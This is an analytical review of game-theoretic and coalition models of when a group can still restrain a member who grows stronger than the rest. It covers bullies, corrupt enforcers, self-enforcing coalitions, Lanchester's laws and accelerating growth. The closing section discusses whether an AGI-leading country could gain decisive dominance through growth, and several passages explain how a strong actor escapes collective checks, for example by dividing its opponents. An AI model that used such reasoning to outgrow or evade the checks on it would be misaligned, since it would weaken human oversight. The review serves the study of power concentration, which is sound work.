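A member too strong for its neighbours to punish may still need them for something. Several models make some players stronger from the start or let players gain strength as they play. Cooperation survives in some of these models but not in others, largely because they differ in what the strong player needs from the rest.

### A convention that avoids fights

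Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) asked in *Avoiding the bullies* whether a group can keep a rule for dividing resources when some members win every fight. Their players meet in pairs and play the hawk-dove game, a standard model of conflict in which each player either fights for a resource (hawk) or gives way (dove). The table shows a player's payoffs in the main simulations.

| Player's choice | Other player is a hawk | Other player is a dove |
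|---|---|---|
| Hawk | f if stronger, 0 if weaker | 1 |
| Dove | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The variable f is what the stronger player gets when both fight. At f = 0, neither player gains anything from a fight, so being stronger gives no advantage. At f = 1, the stronger player gets as much as if the weaker player had given way.

Suppose first that f is 0. Without a way to coordinate, players end up playing hawk half the time, a quarter of all meetings are fights, and the average payoff is 0.5. Players can do better with a convention based on who is visiting whom. Under the host-guest convention, visitors play hawk and hosts play dove, so nobody fights, and a player who visits as often as it hosts averages 0.7. Under the opposite convention, ownership, hosts play hawk and visitors play dove, which works equally well among equals.

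In this model, the convention lasts without punishment because a host who breaks it by fighting an aggressive visitor gets 0 instead of 0.4. A host who wins the fight no longer does worse by breaking the convention.

### Random partners

In the first version of the model, 20 players with fixed ranks meet at random, and the higher-ranked player wins any fight. Against a dove, the top player always does better as a hawk. Against another hawk, its payoff is f if it fights and 0.4 if it gives way. Once f reaches 0.4, the top player has no reason to give way, and in the simulations it abandoned the convention at that value. Foley and colleagues call such a player a bully.

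As f rises, other players also start to do best by always fighting. A player who outranks a share R of the others reaches this point when R × f reaches 0.4, which gives the following numbers.

| f | Players out of 20 who do best by always fighting |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 9 |
| 0.76 | 10 |

A few bullies do not destroy the host-guest convention for everyone else. The weakest player gains 0.4 by playing hawk when it visits a host who gives way, and loses 0.4 when it visits a bully. It therefore benefits from following the convention until about half the hosts are bullies, which happens at f = 0.76. In the simulations, the convention collapsed at a slightly lower f, near 0.7. After that, the stronger half of the players always fought and the weaker half always gave way.

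The top player's threshold of 0.4 is the same in a group of any size. Players meet one at a time, so 19 weaker players are no more dangerous to the strongest than one would be. Models of coalitions drop the assumption of one-at-a-time meetings, so the weak can join forces, as Hobbes expected them to.

### Choosing partners

The second version adds partner choice. Each round, every player picks another player to visit, and tends to return to hosts it has done well with. Hosts cannot turn visitors away. Foley and colleagues ran each simulation for a million rounds and averaged the results over 200 runs.

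The top player still became a bully at f = 0.4, but the convention survived among most of the others at every value of f. Visitors who fought a bully and lost learned to go elsewhere, until the top player had no visitors. The share of players who nearly always fought peaked at about 20 percent at f = 0.7 and fell to about 15 percent at f = 0.9. When f is close to 1, the top player does equally well against every host and visits them all. The others then receive more aggressive visitors and have more reason to give way at home.

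Isolation leaves the bully earning about 30 percent less than the other players. A bully with no visitors still earns 1 per round from its own visit, because its host gives way. The other 19 players also earn 1 from their own visits, and together they receive 20 visits, each worth 0.4 to the host, so they average about 1.42. With fixed ranks, the weakest players earn the most, because everyone wants to visit them.

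Partner choice does not protect every rule, however. Once f exceeds 0.4, only the host-guest convention survives. Ownership would protect weak members' property, but it disappears because strong visitors gain nothing by giving way to weak hosts. The host-guest convention lets visitors take the resource, so a bully who takes it from a weak host is behaving like any other visitor. The bully breaks the convention only when hosting, and others can avoid this by not visiting.

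### When gains bring power

In the third version, a player's rank depends on its accumulated payoffs, so it changes during the game. Of the three versions, this one is closest to a race between a growing member and a group. Players who attract many visitors grow richer and rise in rank. They then learn that they win fights, start fighting at home, and lose their visitors. Their income falls behind, their rank drops, and they learn to give way again, which brings the visitors back. Every player spends about the same time at each rank, so nobody stays ahead for long. About 11 percent of meetings are fights, compared with 31 percent when partners are random.

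A group can weaken a bully by isolating it only if there is partner choice and ranks can change. Without partner choice, nobody can isolate the bully, and if ranks are fixed, the bully keeps its strength even when isolated.

Isolation also takes time. Foley and colleagues slowed the rate at which players revised their choice of partners, and the cycles became much longer. At f = 0.4, a cycle outlasted the million rounds in 2.5 percent of simulations when partner choice adapted at a tenth of the normal speed, and in 25 percent at a hundredth. At f = 0.7 and a hundredth of the speed, this happened in only 1 percent, so a bully can stay near the top longer when its advantage is small. Stronger players turn aggressive sooner and so lose their visitors sooner.

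The strong player loses power only because its power comes from hosting others. In another test, Foley and colleagues subtracted a constant from each payoff before calculating ranks, so that giving way as a host no longer raised a player's rank. The cycles disappeared and ranks changed roughly at random, although most players still followed the convention.

An agent that can grow alone escapes punishment in a similar way. If a bully has an outside income of 0.42 per round that also counts towards its rank, it keeps up with the average player despite having no visitors. To stay ahead of a popular host, who earns 2.2 from three visitors per round, it needs 1.2. A bully that could make two visits per round would earn 2 and beat the average without any outside income, but the model allows each player exactly one visit.

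Foley and colleagues also assume that f is the same however large the gap in rank, and that bullies cannot obstruct the others, for example by stopping them from visiting each other. Their result is good evidence that a group can restrain a strong member without organising, if the member depends on the group and the group can do without the member. It is little evidence about a member who can force others to deal with it or who no longer depends on the group.

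### A strong minority that punishes everyone else

Avoidance is harder when everyone shares a public good, because a selfish member benefits from it even if others refuse to deal with them. Eldakar, Kammeyer and colleagues (2018) modelled altruism and punishment in *Hypocrisy and Corruption*, using groups where powerful members can more easily punish others and escape punishment themselves. When power was very unequal, a powerful selfish minority kept the majority altruistic. When power was more equal, altruists punished collectively and the society was more egalitarian. Cooperation persisted in both cases, but the strongest members followed the rule only in the second.

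The four-player token game shows why a selfish member might enforce a rule that it breaks. Suppose the fourth player is too strong to punish and contributes nothing, which leaves it with 44 tokens and the three contributors with 24 each. If one of them stops contributing, that player gains 12 tokens and the strong player loses 8. The strong player can take 12 tokens from the new defector by spending 12/e tokens, where e is the number of tokens removed by each token spent. If this makes the defector contribute again, the strong player recovers what it spent in the next round whenever e is above 1.5. A weaker member whose e is below 1.5 would not recover its spending in that round, so it has less reason to take over the punishing.

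*Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* explains that defectors have an incentive to punish because it leaves them more cooperators to exploit. Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán (2011) added unequal power between punishers and the rest. In their model, cooperation can persist if punishers are powerful and use that power to exempt themselves from the rule they enforce. *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* calls this arrangement corruption and notes that biologists have documented it among social wasps and ants.

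Such an order solves the second-order free-rider problem, because the strong member profits from punishing and does not need others to share the cost. It may also leave the weak members better off than no enforcement would, since they end the token game with 24 tokens instead of 20.

Whether the institution has survived depends on which members it has to bind. Someone still detects and punishes violations, and most members still obey, so for the majority it meets the definition of an enforcement institution. But the group can no longer make its strongest member worse off for breaking the rule, so this counts as a failure to establish enforcement in time, even if nearly everyone cooperates.

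The weak players' 24 tokens are not secure either. A member who can punish them for not contributing can also threaten them unless they hand over more. If they can leave with their 20 tokens, it can take at most 4 from each before leaving is better. If they cannot leave, only the strong member's own interest limits what it takes. Their contributions are worth 24 tokens to it in this example. If it can get those tokens elsewhere, it has less reason to limit what it takes and little reason to go on enforcing the rule.

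*Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* describes a model in which small payments to punishers can destabilise corrupt enforcement, even when power is unequal, and allow punishers who also obey the rule to spread. This suggests paying enforcers early, while the group can still choose them, since paying a member who already takes whatever it wants would probably achieve less.

All of this also assumes that the weak comply when punished. In an experiment with strong and weak players (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015, *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*), defectors were no more likely to start cooperating when their partner both cooperated and punished them than when their partner only cooperated.

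### Strength that changes what cooperation is worth

Members can also enforce cooperation by refusing to cooperate with those who defect. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) models pairs who meet repeatedly, with probability w of another round after each one. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c. A strong player who cooperates gives its weak partner (1 + α)b and gets (1 − α)b when the partner cooperates, so α measures the inequality. Players either always defect or use tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move.

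A strong player that defects against tit-for-tat collects (1 − α)b once and nothing afterwards. If it cooperates, it earns (1 − α)b − c in every round. Comparing the two shows that cooperation is stable only if

w > c / ((1 − α)b).

With b = 1 and c = 0.4, equal partners can sustain cooperation only if w, the probability of meeting again, is above 0.4. At α = 0.5, w must be above 0.8. At α = 0.6, no probability is high enough, because the strong player gives up 0.4 to cooperate and gets only 0.4 back. The weak player would still gain from cooperating, so the strong player is the first to have a reason to stop.

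The formula includes what the weak player can give, but not what the strong player can. If one member became more productive while the others stayed as useful to it as before, the condition would not change. Colnaghi and colleagues kept the total benefit at 2b, so whenever one partner became more powerful, the other became less useful. Their result therefore gives more reason to worry about growth that makes other members' help less valuable than about growth in general.

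Guo, Shen and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Complex Pathways to Cooperation Emergent from Asymmetry in Heterogeneous Populations*. They used the opposite definition of strength, in which strong players gain more from cooperation than weak ones. One cooperator in a pair is enough to benefit both players. A lone cooperator has 1 deducted from their payoff, while two cooperators share that deduction. In one example, the benefit is 0.85 for a weak player and 1.7 for a strong one. A weak player who cooperates alone therefore has a net loss of 0.15, while a strong one has a net gain of 0.7, so strong players have a reason to cooperate even with a defector.

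In a large population where anyone can meet anyone, cooperation rises with the share of strong players, provided that strong players gain even when they are the only ones cooperating. On a lattice, cooperation is highest when strong and weak players are both common and the difference between them is moderate. Guo and colleagues found that weak players then separate strong defectors from clusters of cooperators. Neighbours have little reason to copy a weak defector. In the example, it earns at most 3.4 from its four neighbours, while a strong cooperator with two cooperating neighbours earns 3.8. When the difference in strength is very large, cooperation instead increases with the share of strong players.

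So a growing member may become more or less willing to cooperate, depending on how it grows. A large farm that uses most of a canal's water has good reason to maintain the canal even if its neighbours do nothing, as in Guo and colleagues' model. If the farm then drills its own wells, its neighbours' work on the canal is worth less to it, and it becomes more like the strong player in Colnaghi and colleagues' model.

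Colnaghi and colleagues also studied the snowdrift game, which has the same structure as hawk-dove, with players who alternated between strong and weak positions. When partners were unlikely to meet again, the most successful strategy was to cooperate with equal and stronger partners but defect against weaker ones. Weak players accepted this because they could expect to do the same when they became strong. They would have no such compensation if one member were always the strongest.

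This outcome is similar to the deference that Foley and colleagues observed. They count a host who gives way to a strong visitor as keeping the convention, whereas Colnaghi and colleagues count the same meeting as one cooperator and one defector. The two groups' disagreement about whether cooperation survives inequality is therefore partly a matter of definition. The rest comes mainly from partner choice, which Colnaghi and colleagues' players do not have.

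### Unequal fines between two subgroups

The models described so far either leave out fines or make the strong nearly immune to them. The two-subgroup model of Feng and colleagues covers the cases in between. Its members fine only defectors from the other subgroup. In one set of calculations, the stronger subgroup makes up 40 percent of the population, members meet in random groups of five, and each contribution returns 0.4 less to the contributor than they put in.

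With equal fines of 0.4, members of the stronger subgroup do better by contributing if more than 61 percent of the weaker subgroup contribute and punish. If the fine imposed by the weaker subgroup falls to 0.2, and the stronger subgroup loses less by punishing, this threshold rises to 87 percent. The calculations started with 67 percent of the weaker subgroup contributing, which was enough with equal fines, but with unequal fines everybody ended up defecting.

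Feng and colleagues' own stability condition implies that full cooperation can remain stable under unequal fines, although they concluded that such fines eliminate it. When everyone else contributes, a defector from the stronger subgroup meets an average of 2.4 members of the weaker subgroup. Defecting saves 0.4 but incurs 2.4 fines, so it is unprofitable unless each fine is below about 0.17. At a fine of 0.2, full cooperation is still stable, but a group that starts with too few contributors cannot reach it.

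Nobody in this model punishes members of their own subgroup, so only punishment by the strong keeps the weak contributing. The model therefore poorly describes a group with a single powerful member. If the stronger subgroup were 1 percent of the population, each of its members would have to impose fines of more than 10 to deter the weak, compared with 0.25 when it is 40 percent. In a group with one strong member, the others would also need to punish each other.

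Full cooperation is easier to keep than to reach, so establishing enforcement early lets the weaker subgroup deter the stronger one for longer. For example, the stronger subgroup's growth might halve the weaker one's fine every year, starting from 0.4. If everyone already contributes, deterrence lasts about 15 months. If only 67 percent of the weaker subgroup contribute, and their number does not increase, the fine becomes too small to deter the stronger subgroup after two to six months. The fines and the rate of growth are the same in both cases, so the extra time comes entirely from having established enforcement before the subgroups' strength diverged.

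## Coalition models of when the rest can still remove the strongest member

In coalition models, members choose whom to join forces with. These models can therefore show when the rest will combine against the strongest member, and when they will hold back because they might turn on each other once they have removed that member.

### A majority of power and no binding promises

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, studied groups that have no institutions to make political promises binding. Each member has a fixed amount of power, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' power. A coalition with more power than all the other members combined can expel them. The same rule then applies to those who remain, so more expulsions may follow. When the expulsions stop, the remaining members divide a prize in proportion to their power, and those expelled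 get nothing.

Members cannot commit to sparing an ally later, so a coalition lasts only if it is self-enforcing. A single member is always self-enforcing, but a pair is self-enforcing only if the two are exactly equal in strength, because otherwise the stronger one expels the weaker.

A group of three members, A, B and C, with powers of 3, 4 and 5, can last. A and B have a combined power of 7 and could expel C, but B would then expel A, so A refuses. The weaker member of any other pair refuses for the same reason, so the three stay together without trusting each other. A group of three breaks up only if one member has more power than the other two combined, as with powers of 3, 4 and 8.

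*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) also considers a group with a fourth member, D, whose power is 10. D is twice as strong as the next strongest member, but the other three have a combined power of 12 and are safe with each other once D is gone, so they expel D. D cannot prevent this by offering two of them an alliance. No two of the others have a combined power of more than 9, so D could expel both partners afterwards, and it cannot bind itself not to. This commitment problem, which comes from D's strength, makes D an unacceptable ally.

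*Too Big to Prevail* similarly predicts that a player can suffer from being "too strong" when coalition members can renegotiate their shares after joining. An experiment confirmed this.

### A fourth member that grows

The table below keeps the power of A, B and C at 3, 4 and 5 and varies D's. It is a calculation from Acemoglu and colleagues' rule, not a result they reported. Where several self-enforcing coalitions could win, the one with the least total power forms, because its members get the largest shares.

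| D's power | Members who remain |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | A, B and C |
| 1 to 5 | A, B and D |
| 5 to 12 | A, B and C |
| Above 12 | D alone |

A and B remain whenever D's power is below 12. Once D has a power of 1, it is strong enough to help A hold off B, and A and B then choose the weaker of C and D as their third partner. D therefore becomes a target when it overtakes C, and stops being one when it outweighs A, B and C combined.

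The others can act while D's power grows from 5 to 12, which is 1.26 doublings. If D's power doubles every year, they have about 15 months. If their own power also grows by 20 percent a year, they have about 21 months.

The first part of this period depends on how the survivors divide the prize. When D has 6, A gets 25 percent of the prize in a coalition with B and C, but 23 percent in one with B and D. If survivors shared equally instead, A and B would have no reason to prefer C to D. They would reliably exclude D only once its power exceeded 9, because no two of the others could then hold it in check. This would shorten the period to 0.42 doublings of D's power, or five months at the same rate of growth. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* (Jandoc, 2016) likewise found that the way members divide the prize can lead them to disagree about which coalition should form.

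The calculation also assumes that the others can act at any time, but in Luo (2023), *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, a ruler must wait for opportunities to grab power and an opposition must wait for opportunities to fight. If opportunities to expel D came at random, once per doubling on average, the chance that none came during the 1.26 doublings would be 28 percent.

More seriously, the table treats each level of D's power as a new game with all four members present. Suppose the members first play when D has 3. A, B and D then expel C, so C is gone by the time D becomes dangerous. A will not join B in expelling D, because B would then expel A. D therefore never faces a coalition that could remove it, and it rules alone once its power passes 7.

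A and B could avoid this by siding with C and expelling D while it is still weak. This would reduce A's share from 30 to 25 percent, a small loss compared with being expelled later. But they would have to foresee D's growth, which Acemoglu and colleagues' model leaves out because it holds power fixed. Jandoc let each member's power change with the share of the prize it wins, and found that in some cases no rule for choosing coalitions guarantees self-enforcing ones.

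### Replacing a leader instead of expelling it

The others may not need to expel a growing member if they can stop its growth. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, describe a ruling party with three factions, again with powers of 3, 4 and 5. The faction that holds the leadership gains 1 unit of power per period. If the strongest faction leads, it has 6 in the second period and 7 in the third. It would have 8 in the fourth, enough to expel the other two, so they vote to replace it as leader in the third.

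They wait that long because each faction loses a little whenever the leader changes. The new leader comes from the weakest faction, which takes longest to become dangerous. The old leader's faction keeps its 7 units.

The timing in this example is risky because at 7 the two smaller factions together have exactly as much power as the leader's faction, so the vote is tied. Egorov and Sonin also give a general rule that puts the change one period before the leader's power equals that of the others combined, which here would be at 6.

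Replacement is milder than expulsion, so the growing faction has less reason to resist it. Replacement works because the faction's growth comes from an office that the others can take away. A member that grows through its own trade or inventions would keep growing after losing the leadership.

### One member more or fewer

Coalitions in this model can collapse when a single member joins or leaves. Egorov and Sonin note that if all members are almost equally strong, a group is stable only if its size is one less than a power of two, such as 3, 7 or 15. A group of seven is stable because any majority within it would itself break up. If one of the seven dies, three of the remaining six can expel the other three. If an eighth member joins, seven of them expel one.

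Acemoglu and colleagues illustrated this fragility with the Soviet leadership after Stalin's death in 1953. In Egorov and Sonin's version, Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin are the three weakest members, with powers of 3, 4 and 5. Beria, who ran the security police, has 10 and Stalin has 20.

The coalition of all five is stable. The other four have 22 units of power and could expel Stalin, but the three weakest would then expel Beria. So Beria has no reason to take part, and the others are too weak without him. Any smaller coalition that included Stalin would leave him stronger than all his partners combined. Stalin's death ended this balance, and the three weakest members removed Beria.

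The example illustrates the model but is poor evidence for it. The outcome depends on the members' powers, which are not measurements. If Beria's power had been 4.5, the rule would have kept him in the coalition and expelled the member with 5. Gehlbach and colleagues call the example stylized, and Egorov and Sonin call the model conceptual and warn readers not to mistake convenient game theory for a description of an actual dictatorship. The trio that removed Beria also did not last, although it is stable in the model. Khrushchev forced Malenkov out as premier in 1955 and took the post from Bulganin in 1958.

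The same rule can make a growing fifth member harder to remove. Suppose E joins members with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. No self-enforcing coalition can exclude E at any power between 2 and 22, because every coalition strong enough to do so needs the member with 10, who would be removed next. Above 22, E rules alone. The other four have nearly twice as much power as A, B and C had against D, but the period for action falls from 1.26 doublings to nothing.

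If the three weakest could make a binding promise to spare that member, the four could expel E whenever E's power was below 22. A group may therefore gain more from making promises binding than from adding power to the coalition. This is a reason to set up courts, guarantees or other ways to enforce agreements among the rest before one member becomes dangerous.

### Alliances that form through fighting

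In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, members calculate every later expulsion before they join a coalition. Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, considered this unrealistic for apes and early humans, and instead modelled members who remember only whom they have fought beside and against.

Each member has a fixed fighting ability, chosen at random between 0 and 10, and an affinity towards every other member, which starts at zero. Each fight starts between two members chosen at random. In the standard settings, each of the others has a 50 percent chance of noticing a fight. Those who notice consider the two fighters in random order and may help one of them. The chance of helping a fighter is 5 percent at zero affinity and rises towards 100 percent as affinity grows.

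After the fight, affinities rise by 1 between winners and by 0.5 between losers, and fall by 0.5 in both directions between opponents. All affinities fade towards zero over time. Winning together makes two members a little more likely to help each other again, so chance partnerships can grow into lasting alliances.

Such alliances appear suddenly in the simulations. Small increases in group size, awareness of fights or readiness to help could take a group from no alliances to at least one whose members always supported each other. Slower fading of affinities had the same effect. A group close to forming an alliance may therefore show little sign of it until shortly beforehand. Members of the same alliance do about equally well whatever their own fighting ability, but success can differ greatly between alliances, so the strongest alliance can still dominate most of the group.

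In the model, one alliance comes to include everybody only if there are births and deaths, and newcomers take over the social ties of a parent or role model. Large alliances win more fights, and successful members pass on their ties more often, so the largest alliance keeps growing. If newcomers copy these ties faithfully, the whole group can end up in one alliance within several generations. Its members then share success almost equally, despite large differences in strength.

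A generation in these simulations lasts about 1,000 units of time, and each member starts about one fight per unit. If each member started one fight a week, a generation would last about 19 years, and an alliance of the whole group would take several times as long to form, far too slow to stop a member whose power doubled every year. Smaller alliances form within the first 1,000 units, so they might form in time to stop a member whose power grew more slowly.

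The group-wide alliance may not last. In one run with complete copying of ties, an alliance was fairly stable while at least one outsider remained. It grew to include the whole group around time 5,200 and soon broke up, because its members had only each other left to fight. In another run, where affinities faded half as fast, the group-wide alliance survived. A dangerous member outside the alliance may therefore help hold it together, and the alliance may be weakest soon after it has dealt with that member.

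Whether a group-wide alliance is stable also depends on how allies react to defeat. Gavrilets and colleagues found that such an alliance cannot be stable if the four changes in affinity after a fight average below zero. The average is +0.125 in the standard settings, but it would be −0.125 if losers turned against each other as much as against their opponents. This risk is greater when one member is growing stronger, because its opponents will lose more often.

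The model assumes that members decide whom to help without considering who is likely to win. This assumption favors alliances, because people who do consider it may stay out of fights against the strongest member and so be slower to ally against it.

### Adding strengths or counting numbers twice

Acemoglu and colleagues measure a coalition's strength by adding up its members' power, whereas Gavrilets and colleagues multiply the members' total strength by their number. In the Gavrilets model, a coalition's probability of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both sides' strengths.

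The difference is large for a lone agent facing a group. The table gives the strength at which the agent has even odds against members who each have a strength of 1, and the number of doublings it needs to reach that strength from 1.

| Members who fight together | If strengths add up | Under the square rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 (3.3 doublings) | 100 (6.6 doublings) |
| 5 | 5 (2.3 doublings) | 25 (4.6 doublings) |
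| 2 | 2 (1 doubling) | 4 (2 doublings) |

If the agent grows at a constant rate, it takes twice as long to outgrow a coalition of any size under the square rule as it does when members' strengths simply add up. The square rule also doubles the time the coalition loses when members stay away. If only half of the coalition joins the fight, the agent needs one doubling fewer when strengths add up and two fewer under the square rule. Accelerating growth would shorten all these times.

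The square rule also gives the group more time to exclude the growing D. If it replaces addition in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, A, B and C have a combined strength of 12 × 3 = 36, so they can exclude D until it grows from 5 to 36. D's growth to 36 takes 2.85 doublings, compared with 1.26 under addition, or 34 months instead of 15 if D doubles every year.

How much a side gains from having more members depends on how many can attack at once. Johnson and MacKay (2015) explain this in *Fight the power* with equations that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. If a fight consists of one-on-one duels, a side's strength is its members' fighting ability multiplied by their number. If everyone can attack at once, each side inflicts losses in proportion to its own numbers. The larger side then loses fewer members and has more attackers for each opponent, so its strength rises with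 the square of its numbers. For example, a side with 20 percent more members loses to one with 30 percent more fighting ability per member in duels, but wins when all can attack, because 1.2² is 1.44, which is greater than 1.3.

Joining a fight is also safer on the larger side. A member of a side that outnumbers equally able opponents three to one has a 1 in 3 chance of dying in a series of duels fought to the end, but only about a 1 in 18 chance when everyone can attack at once. This supports the assumption of Boyd, Gintis and Bowles that each punisher's loss falls with the square of the number of punishers. The lower risk also weakens one motive for leaving the fight to others, but doesn't remove it.

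A strong agent can remove the advantage of numbers by dividing its opponents. Under the square rule, the agent loses strength equal to that of each group it defeats. Ten members who attack together match an agent with a strength of 100. If the agent can fight them as two groups of five, it needs a strength of only 50. If it can fight them one at a time, it needs only 10, the same as under simple addition. A coalition against a growing member therefore has to act together as well as be large enough.

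Evidence for the square rule in human battles is thin. Johnson and MacKay report that most outcomes on land and in the air are closer to the rule for duels, because the weaker side can usually keep its opponents from all attacking at once. They argue that the square rule better fits raids and ambushes, where several attackers surround a few victims.

Animal studies give the square rule some support. *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle* found that a model based on it predicted when wild chimpanzees were willing to approach the recorded calls of strangers. This shows when chimpanzees will fight, but not who wins. Green, Thompson and Cant (2022), in *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success*, analysed 19 years of fights between groups of banded mongooses. The number of males and the age of the oldest male had the strongest influence on which group won, so one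 experienced member can matter as well as numbers.

A group can also lose its advantage in numbers when the means of fighting change. Gavrilets and colleagues speculate that this happened when egalitarian societies gave way to the first states, as control of weapons, food and information came to matter more than the size of a coalition. This shift would have made individuals more unequal and the square rule inapplicable. If a coalition's strength became the sum of its members' strengths instead, the chance that an agent of strength 20 beats ten members of strength 1 would rise from 17 to 67 percent.

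## Models of one actor growing faster than the rest

The calculation for the growing member D took D's growth as given and showed when the others would act. Growth models address the prior question of when a lead widens by itself. This depends mostly on whether an actor's growth rate rises with its size.

### Three laws of growth

Suppose a leader of size 1 faces ten others, each of size 0.5, who together are five times its size. Size here means economic output, which an actor may or may not be able to convert into power. If everyone grows by 5 percent a year, the leader's share of the total stays at one sixth.

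If the leader grows by 10 percent a year and the others by 5 percent, its share tends to one. It passes the others' combined size after

ln(others' combined size / leader's size) / (difference in growth rates),

which here is ln(5)/0.05, or 32 years. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes a historical change of this kind. Most economies grew at similarly slow rates for centuries, until the Industrial Revolution made industrialising nations grow faster than the rest.

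In the third case, growth accelerates, and everyone follows the same law:

growth per year = 0.1 × size².

The leader again starts at 10 percent a year and the others at 5 percent, but each actor's rate now rises as it grows. An actor that starts at size x reaches x/(1 − 0.1xt) after t years. The leader's first doubling takes 5 years, its second 2.5 and its third 1.25. After 8.9 years, the leader has a size of 9 and each of the ten others has 0.9, so the leader passes their combined size.

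| Growth | Leader passes the other ten combined | Leader has 99% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year for everyone | never | never |
| 10% for the leader, 5% for the others | 32 years | 124 years |
| 0.1 × size² for everyone | 8.9 years | 10.0 years |

Under the third law, each of the others is always ten years behind the leader. The leader grows by more in each decade than in the one before, so a head start is enough to widen the gap.

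Acceleration also makes extra coalition members less useful. Passing twenty others instead of ten takes the leader 14 more years at fixed growth rates, but only seven more months when growth accelerates. Even applying the square rule to the ten others' combined strength delays the leader by only one year.

The formula implies that the leader becomes infinitely large in year ten, which is impossible. Something would slow it down first, such as a shortage of energy or materials. If it stopped growing at eight times its starting size, it would never pass the other ten combined, and they would eventually catch up. So the prediction depends on how long growth can accelerate as well as on who starts ahead.

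Chance has little effect on this outcome once the actors are large, though it can matter earlier. In one mathematical model, balls fall one at a time into bins, and a bin with n balls receives the next one with probability proportional to n^p. *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* reports that one of two bins ends up with almost all the balls if p is above 1, while their shares even out if p is below 1. The accelerating example corresponds to p = 2. Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, proved that when p is above 1 and there are already many balls, a bin with more than half of them will very probably keep its lead.

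### When the others share

In the accelerating example, each of the ten others grows alone. If they traded and shared technology so freely that their growth rate depended on their combined size of 5, they would start at 50 percent a year while the leader started at 10 percent. They would far outgrow the leader within two years, under the same growth law that made the leader win before. If the leader joined them in a single economy, everyone would grow at the same rate and the leader would keep its one-sixth share of the total.

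Copying from the leader helps less. If each follower's growth rate depends half on its own size and half on the leader's, the leader still pulls ahead, but it must reach a size of 81 instead of 9 before it passes the other ten. This delays it by only a year, because by then it is growing so fast. Partial copying therefore protects the others mainly when growth will soon reach a ceiling. For example, a leader that could grow only fiftyfold would pass followers who copied nothing, but not followers who copied partially.

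### Power as something to accumulate

A lead can also widen because the others stop trying to keep up. Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, modelled power as an asset that raises the chance of winning conflicts over resources. Players pay to add to their power, each further addition costs more than the last, and power decays without upkeep. In each period, they compete for a prize worth 1. A player with power x wins with probability

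p = e^(λx) / (the sum of e^(λx) over all players),

where λ measures how strongly power affects the outcome. A little more power raises this probability at the rate λ × p × (1 − p). The incentive is strongest for a player with even odds and weak for one who almost always wins or almost always loses.

Closely matched players keep building up power, and none gets ahead. If one player is far ahead, the rest gain little from investing and let their power decay. If a few matched players are ahead of everyone else, they race each other while the others give up. Papazyan proved that the only stable outcomes are equality, oligarchy (several players hold the maximum power and the rest have none), and dictatorship (only one player has any power). An unequal outcome is stable if the powerful gain enough from keeping their power and the powerless gain too little from starting to acquire it. This can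 hold even if the leader's costs are no lower than the others'.

Equality at maximum power becomes harder to sustain as the group grows. With N equal players, each wins with probability 1/N, so the incentive to stay at maximum power is λ(N − 1)/N², which shrinks towards zero. In one of Papazyan's simulations, λ is 4 and the marginal cost of staying at maximum power is 0.3. His condition implies that equality is stable for up to 12 players. With 13, the incentive falls to 0.28, below the marginal cost, so staying at maximum power is no longer worthwhile.

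Under Papazyan's own conditions, a large group in which no one has any power can be stable, although he concluded that only dictatorships and concentrated oligarchies remain stable at that size. This is because a single player gains little from acquiring the first unit of power when there are many others. At the same settings, a member of a powerless group of 13 would gain only 0.28 from that unit, less than the 0.75 needed to acquire it.

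However, this peaceful equality is fragile. Under Papazyan's equations, a member who somehow reached about 27 percent of the maximum power would find it worthwhile to keep growing to the maximum. The others would not respond, because acquiring power would then gain them only a third of what they put into it. A group that relies on nobody having power may therefore need to react to small leads, before its members lose the incentive to compete.

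The result also depends on how far ahead players look. They normally consider only the current period, but if they are patient enough, equality at maximum power becomes the only stable outcome. The model has everyone compete alone, which matters more for a group that wants to punish its strongest member. Papazyan left coalitions for future work and suggested that they might counteract the concentration of power.

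### Outgrowing the world without attacking it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages great enough for an actor to "achieve complete world domination". Military superiority is the obvious route to it. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the country leading in AI could gain such an advantage through economic growth alone.

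Davidson first argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do, could accelerate economic growth, because an economy could then turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

He illustrates the effect with two countries that follow the same accelerating growth path, one of which starts 50 percent larger. At 3 percent growth, that puts it 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the larger country's output is 128 times the other's and more than 99 percent of their combined total. This calculation assumes that the two do not trade or copy each other and that growth becomes this fast before it reaches a limit. With ten of the smaller countries instead of one, the leader's share would be 93 percent.

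Trade raises the share of world output a country needs to outgrow the rest, because other countries can pool their growth, as the ten followers did. Forethought puts the US share at about 25 percent, so the others could form a larger bloc and outgrow it. To prevent this, a country would need more than half of world output. Davidson considers this plausible for the US, because Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise in US output relative to the rest of the world would give the US about 70 percent. This is weak evidence, since Britain started at 1 percent and reached only 8. A bloc of the US and its allies already has slightly more than half.

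Trade could give other countries leverage over a leading country, because no country can make everything it needs and advanced chips depend on suppliers in several countries. Davidson replies that a country with most of world output could accept a temporary loss or withdraw from trade gradually. If cutting off trade reduced every country's output to a third of its previous level, the leader's share of world output would not change.

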